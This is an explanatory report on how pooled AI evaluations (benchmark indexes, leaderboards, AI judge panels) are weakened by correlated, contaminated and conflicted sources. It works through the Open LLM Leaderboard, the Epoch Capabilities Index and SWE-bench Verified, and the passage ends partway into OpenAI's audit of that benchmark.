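# Compromised, conflicted and correlated sources in pooled AI evaluations

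## How evaluations are pooled, and which errors pooling cannot remove

Pooled evaluation combines several tests, graders, reports or forecasts into one score, rank or probability to judge an AI system. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, also lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists as readers of evaluation reports.

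Most of this relies on benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as test datasets and performance metrics that researchers take to represent a task or ability and share to compare models. In practice, a benchmark is a set of questions, an answer key and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score, often the percentage correct. They note that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk".

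A leaderboard ranks models by such scores. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard combined six benchmarks into one score per model, while Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes people cast between pairs of answers. A composite index puts many benchmarks on a single scale of general ability. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch pools benchmarks because a single test can no longer distinguish between models once most of them score near 100%, so a comparison across several years has to combine easy old tests with hard new ones. A forecast aggregate combines several forecasters' probabilities, usually by taking their mean or median. A newer form of pooling is the panel of AI judges, in which several language models grade the same answers and the majority decides.

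All of these are aggregates, and anything that feeds one is a source: a benchmark, a judge, an outside evaluator, a data vendor, a forecaster, or a self-reported score, meaning a result that a developer publishes about its own model. One aggregate can combine different kinds of sources. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from other people's leaderboards, and takes results for the other 14 from developers' reports.

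People pool evaluations because every source makes errors, and averaging tends to cancel those errors, provided they are independent. One test happens to suit a model, another happens not to, and the average is closer to the truth than a typical single test.

### Compromised, conflicted and correlated sources

A compromised source no longer measures what people take it to measure, because its answers leaked, its answer key is wrong, or someone manipulated or breached it. OpenAI published the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and by February 2026 the company was describing it as increasingly contaminated (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). A benchmark is contaminated when a model has trained on its questions, answers or close variants of them, or can look them up during the test.

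A source is conflicted if its owner, funder or staff stand to gain or lose from the result. A developer that reports its own scores can publish only the flattering ones (selective reporting), and Epoch AI concedes that the developer reports it uses might be cherry-picked. Many conflicted sources are accurate, but when one does err, the direction is easy to guess, and several sources with the same interest will err in the same direction.

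Correlated sources make errors together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is the clearest case of a source that is conflicted, compromised and correlated at once. It is conflicted because OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the statements and solutions to all but a 50-question holdout, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It was also compromised by errors in 42% of problems, which a June 2026 correction addressed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The correlation arises because the Epoch index includes FrontierMath's easier tiers and its hardest tier as separate benchmarks, so any habit or oversight of the people who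 built it can count more than once.

### How much a correlated source adds

Suppose n sources each report a model's true score plus an error. Every error has the same variance s² (its average squared size, if the errors average out to zero), and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which is 0 when one error carries no hint of the other and 1 when the two always move together. The variance of the sum of n errors contains n terms of size s², one for each source, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. The mean divides the sum by n, so its variance divides by n²:

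variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

This equals s²/n when r = 0, so adding sources can make the error arbitrarily small. But if r is positive, the expression never falls below rs², however many sources there are.

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would do as well as the correlated ones in hand. If m independent sources have variance s²/m, setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives:

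effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more such sources cannot raise this number above 1/r, which here is 2. If each source is typically off by 10 points on a test, the mean of ten independent sources is typically off by 3.2 points. At r = 0.5, the mean of ten sources is typically off by 7.4 points, and the mean of infinitely many by 7.1.

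| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.1, which most people would call negligible, already costs nearly half of a panel of ten.

The arithmetic is much older than AI. Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the design effect. They use it because neighbours tend to answer alike, so a thousand interviews in fifty villages give less information than a thousand spread across a country. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the corresponding limits for sources with dependent estimation errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*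 (1991) examined the case of adding an expert whose views correlate with those of the existing group. A common cause of such correlation is shared information, the subject of *Combining Overlapping Information*, since experts who have read the same reports partly repeat them.

The formula assumes equal weights and errors of equal size. Unequal correlations matter little, because for a plain mean the average correlation can replace r.

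Researchers can apply the formula to AI judges by giving them questions with trusted answers and measuring their errors. Kohli gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 items from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the answer key. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18. The first five judges accounted for 1.96 of that, and the other four added 0.22. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

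Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors are more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), so the ten count as 3.5 independent judges. They then tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from competing companies.

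Treating votes as independent can make tests find significant differences too often. In one part of their data, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one set of answers to the other. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they counted each answer pair once.

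The effective number measures precision lost to correlation and does not predict how often a majority will be right. A few good judges can be more accurate than a more varied but less able panel, even if they share their rare mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the majority vote of the three highly correlated judges from competing companies was still more accurate than the larger panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

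### A bias that sources share

The variance formula covers errors that scatter around the truth, but not errors that all go in the same direction. If someone has inflated four of ten scores by 10 points each, the mean rises by 4 points (4 × 10/10). If all ten are inflated, it rises by 10. Adding sources helps only if the new ones are not inflated, and even then it reduces the error without removing it.

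Agreement between the sources does not show that the pooled score is accurate, either. For example, a model might score 60 on six tests and 50 on four harder ones, for a mean of 56. If the answers to the four harder tests leak and raise its score on each by 10 points, the model scores 60 on all ten. The leak has made the results agree perfectly and the mean 4 points too high.

Correlated scatter is misleading in much the same way. When errors correlate at r, the expected variance between the sources is s²(1 − r), so as r rises, the sources look more consistent while their mean becomes less reliable. In the earlier example of ten sources, each typically off by 10 points, with r = 0.5, an analyst who calculated the margin of error from the visible spread would get about 2.2 points, when the true figure is 7.4.

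The error bars on a single benchmark score also do not account for a model having seen the answers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they allow for the luck of which questions went into the test. With either measure, a leaked benchmark of ten thousand questions gives a very precise but incorrect score.

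### Similar rankings and shared errors

Benchmarks are not suspect merely because they rank models alike. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve benchmarks from a snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that every pair correlated positively, with a mean of 0.79. The formula requires the correlation between errors, but 0.79 is a correlation between scores, so using it to reduce the twelve benchmarks to 1.2 gives a meaningless result. Scores rise and fall together largely because some models are better than others, just as two thermometers in the same garden rise and fall together with the seasons even if their errors are unrelated.

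The correlation between benchmark scores does not show whether the benchmarks' errors are independent, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, models' true ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each benchmark adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 400/500, or 0.8. In the second, ability has a standard deviation of only 15 points, while the errors have a standard deviation of 16.6 and correlate with each other at 0.64. The benchmarks again correlate at 0.8, so the published table of correlations would look the same, but twelve benchmarks are equivalent to twelve independent ones in the first case and to only 1.5 in the second.

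Detecting shared error requires checking whether errors still correlate after accounting for ability. The usual tool is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. It assumes local independence, which means that among models of equal ability, knowing that a model got one question right should not help predict whether it got another right. Any correlation that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty may reflect shared error.

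The evidence on what remains is mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked pairs of questions within single benchmarks and found average leftover correlations near zero. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, for instance, the average was 0.004, and only about 1% of pairs passed the usual threshold for concern. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models across the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It also found a strong general ability, but groups of questions stayed linked under every structure tested, and the links connected questions from different benchmarks.

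The two results are compatible, because the average residual correlation can be near zero even when some questions are dependent on each other. However, a model that has memorised an entire benchmark does well on all of it, and a statistical model fitted to that benchmark alone will count the advantage as ability, so the residual correlations stay small. Low residual correlation within a test is therefore good evidence against duplicated or overlapping questions, but poor evidence against contamination of the whole benchmark.

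Evaluations can also share errors because they share a method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see what made two benchmarks rank models similarly. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, scoring by an AI judge predicted similarity more strongly than a shared subject did. Common tastes among the judges could explain this, but so could a real skill at writing free-form answers that multiple-choice tests miss. Desai and colleagues also did not remove general ability before comparing benchmarks, so their finding is a reason to look for shared error but does not yet measure it.

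For AI judges, the rival explanation is item difficulty rather than ability. The judges may all fail on the same items because those items are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which humans disagreed to a similar degree. A correlation caused by difficulty alone would survive the shuffle. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, does not explain most of it. A composite index cannot be checked this directly, because nobody has an answer key for a model's general ability and the only estimates of it come from the benchmarks under suspicion.

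### Means, medians and the breakdown point

The choice of averaging rule offers some protection. The mean is the sum of the inputs divided by their number. The median is the middle value when the inputs are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle values if the number of inputs is even. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the inputs at each end and averages the rest. For example, a 20% trimmed mean of ten scores drops the two highest and the two lowest.

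Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move the result to any value. For the mean, one bad input is enough if nothing limits its size. Test scores stop at 100, so one score in ten can shift the mean by at most 10 points. The 20% trimmed mean of ten inputs withstands two bad ones and fails at three, while the median withstands bad inputs until they make up half the total.

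The median stays within the range of the sound values as long as fewer than half the inputs are bad. If five of eleven inputs are bad, the six sound values cannot all fit into the five places above the middle or the five below it, so the median must lie between the lowest and highest sound values. If six are bad, that guarantee is gone, because all six could have the same false value, which would then be the median. For example, if six of ten sources read 60 and four read 70 because of inflation, the mean is 64, the 20% trimmed mean is 63.3 and the median is 60. If six are inflated instead of four, the median rises to 70, which is further from the correct value of 60 than the mean of 66.

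When fewer than half the scores are corrupted, the median is guaranteed to stay between the lowest and highest sound scores, but that range can be wide. Suppose ten honest scores run from 51 to 69 in steps of two, so that the mean and median are both 60. Inflating the four lowest by 10 points each raises both the mean and the median to 64. Robust rules are good at limiting the effect of one absurd score, but much less good at limiting several modest inflations that fall within the range of the honest scores. Leaked answers and selective reporting usually produce inflations of this second kind.

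Correlation also changes the chance that at least half the sources are bad at once. If each of ten sources has a one-in-five chance of being bad, independently of the others, that chance is about 3%. If a single shared cause spoils either all ten or none, it is 20%. A majority vote is a median of yes-or-no answers, so it has the same weakness. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard algorithm that estimates each judge's error rates, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

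## The Open LLM Leaderboard and the Epoch Capabilities Index: how much independent evidence many benchmarks hold

The Open LLM Leaderboard tested thousands of AI models on the same six benchmarks under the same conditions, which makes it a good place to measure how much each benchmark adds to the others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched it in the summer of 2023. According to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, the leaderboard's team, led by Clémentine Fourrier, set out to run every model through one public procedure because outsiders often could not reproduce the scores that laboratories published for their own models.

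In June 2024 the team replaced all the leaderboard's tests and released it as version 2. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why. Two of the old tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had appeared in data that developers used to train models to follow instructions. A third, MMLU, had mistakes in its answer key, and a formatting rule in GSM8K unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models. The new tests were IFEval (following explicit instructions), BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects).

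Version 2 lasted less than a year. On 14 March 2025 a user named burtenshaw posted on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and listed community leaderboards that could replace it. The user gave no reason for the closure, but welcomed a future in which many groups share the work instead of relying on one company. Another user complained in a reply that the remaining leaderboards covered only the big providers' models, which left independent developers with nothing to compare their own models against. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the project as archived, after evaluations of more than 11,000 models.

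### Six scores and fewer than two directions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, used the scores of 4,576 models from version 2 to ask how many separate things the six tests revealed about them. Their measure, effective dimensionality, treats each model as a point whose six coordinates are its scores. The calculation first subtracts each test's average, so that a hard test does not count as a difference between models. It then finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to that, and so on until there are six. Each direction has a singular value σ, and σ² is proportional to the variance along it. Then:

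effective dimensionality = (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴

The numerator is the square of the total variance, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of each direction's variance. If all the variance lies in one direction, the two are equal and the result is 1. If K directions share it equally, the result is K. For two tests with equal variance and correlation ρ, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + ρ²). Two uncorrelated tests therefore count as 2, two correlated at 0.5 count as 1.6, and two correlated at 0.96 count as 1.04.

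The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.66, which Sha and Zhao round to 1.7. A single direction carried 75.6% of the variance, so the effective dimensionality had to be between 1.58 and 1.72, no matter how the other 24.4% was divided among the remaining five directions.

BBH and MMLU-Pro were the closest pair, with a rank correlation of 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subsets of the models. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, the test least like the others, changed it by 0.30. The leaderboard's average gave MMLU-Pro and IFEval equal weight, so it counted whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro have in common twice.

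The effective dimensionality of 1.7 shows that the leaderboard's six tests covered a narrow range, but it doesn't show how accurately they measured it, so it doesn't mean they gave only 1.7 tests' worth of evidence. For k tests with equal variance, effective dimensionality is k/(1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between tests. This looks like the effective number of sources, but it uses correlations between scores instead of errors. Six flawless tests of the same ability would have an effective dimensionality of 1. Adding independent random noise to each test would raise the figure, even though it would make the evidence worse.

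Sha and Zhao call the measure a "screening statistic" and warn against reading it as a count of abilities. It overstates the number of dimensions, typically by a factor of about two, when they apply it to individual questions, which a model either passes or fails. The measure was 29 for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only about eight of the benchmark's directions stood out from chance, and only two or three reappeared when they split the models into random halves.

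The result also depends on which models took the tests. MATH and MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models and at −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known ones. Therefore a low figure shows that scores on the tests rise and fall together among the models included, but a future model could still be good at one test and bad at another.

The leaderboard's first place was less stable than its overall order. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. The model that led under equal weights, which ranked only 441st on MATH, lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws.

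Redundancy alone cannot explain why the leader changes with the weights, although Sha and Zhao blame it. If the six tests had ranked the models identically, every set of weights would have produced the same leader. The leader changes because the tests differ and the top models' scores are close together. Dropping MMLU-Pro, for instance, moved the leader to fourth place but kept nine of the top ten models in the top ten. Redundancy matters less visibly, by determining which ability gets extra weight.

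### Fine-tunes and merges as false replication

Models on a leaderboard, like its tests, can provide less independent evidence than their number implies. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard were fine-tunes (existing models trained a little further), merges (several models' weights blended into one) or compressed copies, all derived from a small number of base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the dominant model families.

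Suppose a base model has memorised part of MMLU-Pro, and a hundred people fine-tune it and submit the results. Most of the fine-tuned models inherit the advantage, so their unusually high MMLU-Pro scores share a single cause. Someone studying the table might mistake the pattern for a general fact about how knowledge and reasoning relate.

By the effective-number formula, 4,576 models would be worth about 99 independent models if they belonged to 50 families of equal size and results within a family correlated at 0.5. An analyst who treated all 4,576 as independent would calculate error bars almost seven times too narrow. The 50 families and the correlation are invented, but real evaluations also include many related models. Sha and Zhao count roughly 700 model families in more than 8,400 evaluations across the 22 benchmarks in their study. Their finding about BBH and MMLU-Pro still holds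 up fairly well, because the two tests correlated strongly both within the Qwen family and among models with at least 30 billion parameters. No one family's copies can therefore explain it.

Duplicates are hard to catch. One user asked Hugging Face to find them by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a model's weights. This would catch exact copies, but a few minutes of further training changes the weights and so the hash. A record of which model descends from which would be more useful, but it depends on submitters being honest.

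Ancestry and tuning mattered most at the top of the table. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's general ability while adjusting for its size, its type of tuning and who had contributed it. After this adjustment, about 90% of models in the top tenth of the leaderboard stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% remained in the top 1%. The leaderboard's average was therefore a poor guide to general ability in the part of the table that people looked at most. This does not show that the contributors of the other top models cheated. Some may have had better training recipes, and the adjustment removes the benefit of a good recipe along with the benefit of a leaked test.

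### How the Epoch index turns scores into one number

Epoch AI cannot average raw scores as Hugging Face did, because most models in its index have taken only some of the tests, and 70% on an easy test may be less impressive than 30% on a hard one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that puts them on one scale:

performance = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and no longer a singular value. C is the AI model's capability, the published index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08,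 it needs about 35.

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. A single high score could come from a capable model or an easy test, and only overlaps in which models took which tests can distinguish the two. Suppose a 2023 model and a 2024 model both took one test, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model both took another. The oldest and newest models have no test in common, but the 2024 model links them. Errors also spread through these links. If the second test's answers leaked before the 2026 model was trained, that model's estimated lead grows over both earlier models, even though the 2023 model never took that test.

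The Bayesian estimation starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty, then finds which combinations of values make the observed scores probable. This gives each model a range of plausible capabilities. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range as the model's index value and the middle 90% as its interval. Epoch AI sets the scale by defining GPT-5 as 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 130, so those two models have no interval, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

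Epoch AI's likelihood, the part of its statistical model that gives the probability of each observed score, is a beta distribution, which suits scores because it covers only values between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is the expected performance μ from the equation above, and its standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 5 percentage points, a score typically differs from its expected value by 5 points when that value is 50%, and by 3 points when it is 90%.

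Epoch AI puts the benchmarks on a common range and includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores then fall between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that band reveal little about a model's strength beyond the fact that the test was far too easy or hard for it. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 100%. Epoch AI moves exact zeros and perfect scores slightly inwards, because the beta distribution cannot produce them.

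### One number for capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using an older fitting procedure. They concede that a single number cannot really capture what an AI model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

In the index's defence, benchmarks do tend to rank models alike. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but its description of the method swaps these two figures. The summary is probably right, because Epoch AI describes agreement across categories there as "nearly as high" as agreement within them, which means the figure across categories should be the lower one. The number of benchmarks also differs, with 17 in the summary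 and 15 in the method.

Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models. Epoch AI also points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a benchmark with a long history will seem closely related to almost any other.

The index's correlations with its benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. This is weak support for the index because each benchmark helps determine it. Even ten unrelated tests would each correlate at 0.32 with their average.

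### What an inflated score does to the index

Suppose a model should score 50% on a test but scores 60%, because it saw some answers in training or because its developer picked the best of several runs. Solving the equation for capability, the apparent gain is ln(0.6/0.4)/α, or 0.405/α. On ARC-AGI that is about 2 index points, and on WeirdML about 5, taking each test alone. The same 10 percentage points count for more as scores approach the ceiling:

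| Inflated score | Apparent gain on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Apparent gain on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 70% to 80% | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 85% to 95% | 5.8 | 15.1 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, two points is about seven weeks of progress, and five points is more than four months. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, so a five-point error would put a model's score well outside an interval of that width.

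Pooling shrinks these errors and reverses their order. A steep benchmark locates a model more precisely, so the fit gives it more weight, roughly in proportion to the square of its slope if the tests are equally noisy. If a model has been tested only on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and would score 50% on both without inflation, ARC-AGI gets about 87% of the weight. Inflating the ARC-AGI score by 10 percentage points then raises the pooled estimate by about 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the same inflation on WeirdML. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the steep, low-noise benchmarks, even though a leak on a shallow one causes a larger error when that benchmark is used alone.

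A single leak does little harm in a large pool. With ten tests like ARC-AGI, one inflated score moves the estimate by about 0.2 points, while inflating all ten moves it by the full 1.9 points.

### Errors missing from the 90% intervals

Epoch AI's published likelihood has a noise level for each benchmark but no term for errors shared by several benchmarks, so the fit treats all deviations not explained by capability, difficulty and slope as independent.

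Some shared errors do little harm under this assumption. If a benchmark contains broken questions that no model can answer, every model's score drops and the benchmark looks harder than it is, but the estimated capabilities barely change. When one model's scores deviate in the same direction on several benchmarks, however, the equation can fit them only by raising or lowering that model's estimated capability.

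Developers can easily produce such an error without meaning to. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how choices at each stage of an evaluation, including the wording of the prompt, make it difficult to compare any two scores. A developer that has found the prompts and settings that suit its model will tend to use them on every test it reports, which makes all the scores a little too high.

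The effect on the intervals follows from the formula for correlated sources. Suppose a model has ten scores, each of which alone would typically misplace it by 5 index points. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.6 points. If they correlate at 0.2, it should be plus or minus 4.4, and in that case the narrower interval would contain the true value only about 67% of the time. If all ten scores are too high by the same amount, the interval is too high by that amount but no wider. Overestimating the noise could offset some of these errors, but only by luck.

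Ho and colleagues found signs that models from the same developer deviate from predictions in similar ways. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. The deviations would then reflect real skill rather than measurement error, but they still violate the independence assumption. A second coding benchmark would probably favour Claude again instead of averaging out its advantage, so the mix of subjects in the pool affects which models rank highest.

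### Scores that developers choose to publish

Developers report a substantial part of the data themselves. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) looked at the sources of 4,605 scores in Epoch's public collection. Developers reported 26.0% of them, Epoch AI ran 23.3% itself, and outside leaderboards supplied 33.9%. The other 16.8% had no attributed source. These shares are for the 64-benchmark collection that Zhu analysed, and they may differ somewhat for the index.

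The self-reported scores were also concentrated on the benchmarks where they could do the most damage. Zhu built a separate capability scale that used ten long-running benchmarks as anchors to connect older models with newer ones. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on those ten, against 19% on the rest. One reason is that companies tend to keep reporting scores on old benchmarks after independent testers have moved to harder ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that Epoch took scores for a set of older benchmarks from company reports to widen the range of difficulty.

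Epoch AI concedes that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. To offset this, it adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model scores well. These additions reduce the effect of selective reporting but do not remove it. They also do not address contamination, because a model that has memorised a test's answers will still get them right when Epoch AI runs the test.

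Missing scores matter as much as recorded ones, and some gaps are more harmful than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch tends to evaluate frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. These gaps mostly reduce precision. Epoch decides to skip a small model before knowing how it would score, so the scores it does have are not unusually good or bad for that model.

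A developer usually decides whether to publish a result after seeing it. If a developer runs ten tests on a model and publishes the best five, the published scores will tend to be too high. With independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 index points, they will put the model about 3.7 points too high on average. They will also tend to agree with one another better than five scores picked at random, which makes the result look more reliable. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a score is missing depends on what it was. Epoch's fit uses only the scores it has, so it treats a withheld bad result the same as a test that nobody ran.

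How much developers withhold is unknown, but there is good evidence that they differ widely in which benchmarks they advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Only a few, such as GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, were widely used.

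These figures do not measure cherry-picking directly. Some benchmarks were new, and some tested abilities that only some models have, such as understanding audio. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards and technical reports, where developers often publish fuller results. But the pattern is a problem for any index that relies on overlap, because a benchmark that only one company uses cannot help to compare that company with its rivals unless someone else runs it on the rivals' models. Otherwise, the comparison depends heavily on the few tests everyone reports, which developers also have most reason to optimise for.

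### Google DeepMind's funding

Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the index, and two of the Rosetta Stone paper's five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, worked there. This is a conflict of interest, because the index ranks Google DeepMind's Gemini models against their competitors. Epoch AI discloses the funding in its *Overview* but describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights.

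Because Epoch AI has full rights to the index, Google DeepMind cannot dictate changes to it, though as a funder it still has an interest in the result. The equation takes no account of which company made a model, so any bias would have to come from the choice of benchmarks. More tests like GeoBench would help Gemini, for example, and more like SWE-bench Verified would help Claude. Nothing in the published method suggests that Epoch AI has chosen benchmarks to please its funder, and because the code is public, others can recompute the index without any benchmark they distrust.

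### Stable rankings and unstable distances

Zhu did this kind of recomputation on the separate capability scale. Zhu first looked for anchor benchmarks on which newer models scored differently from older ones of the same estimated ability, as they would if the answers had leaked in the meantime. Nine of the ten anchors could be tested, and six showed such a difference. Changes in how developers train models could also cause it, so leakage is suspected in those six but not proven.

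Removing the six suspect anchors barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but it did change the distances between models. Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast the price of AI at a given level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Taking the capability estimates at face value, removing the anchors lowered the estimated rate of decline from about 59% a year to about 32%. Under Zhu's preregistered method, which allows for uncertainty in each model's capability, the rate dropped from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance.

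Distances between scores matter for the Epoch index too. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The claim that the frontier advances by 14 points a year depends on this. Zhu's method fixes the anchors first and fits everything else around them, which makes it especially sensitive to a bad anchor. Epoch AI fits all its benchmarks at once, so removing the same six benchmarks might change its distances less. Comparing only the rankings would miss changes in distance under either method.

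## SWE-bench Verified: a contaminated benchmark that many rankings relied on

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives a project's code from before the bug was fixed, along with the issue, which is the message reporting the bug. It edits the code, and hidden tests then grade the result. Some of these tests failed until the project's developers fixed the bug, and they check whether the model has fixed it too. Others passed both before and after the developers' fix, and they check that the model's changes didn't break anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

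Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues created the original SWE-bench in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, including 850 from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The projects' developers had written each task's tests to check one particular fix, so the tests could reject other fixes that worked equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where the tests required a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

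OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators cleaned up the benchmark in 2024. They had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three people rated each task, and one serious complaint was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the cleaned version. OpenAI published all the ratings and warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

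The score soon became a standard figure in model launches. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) also found it in sales decks and executive briefings. Epoch AI ran the benchmark itself and included it in its index. Published scores were not always comparable because results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. They rated the risk of contamination as high but estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty.

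### OpenAI's audit

By February 2026, the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

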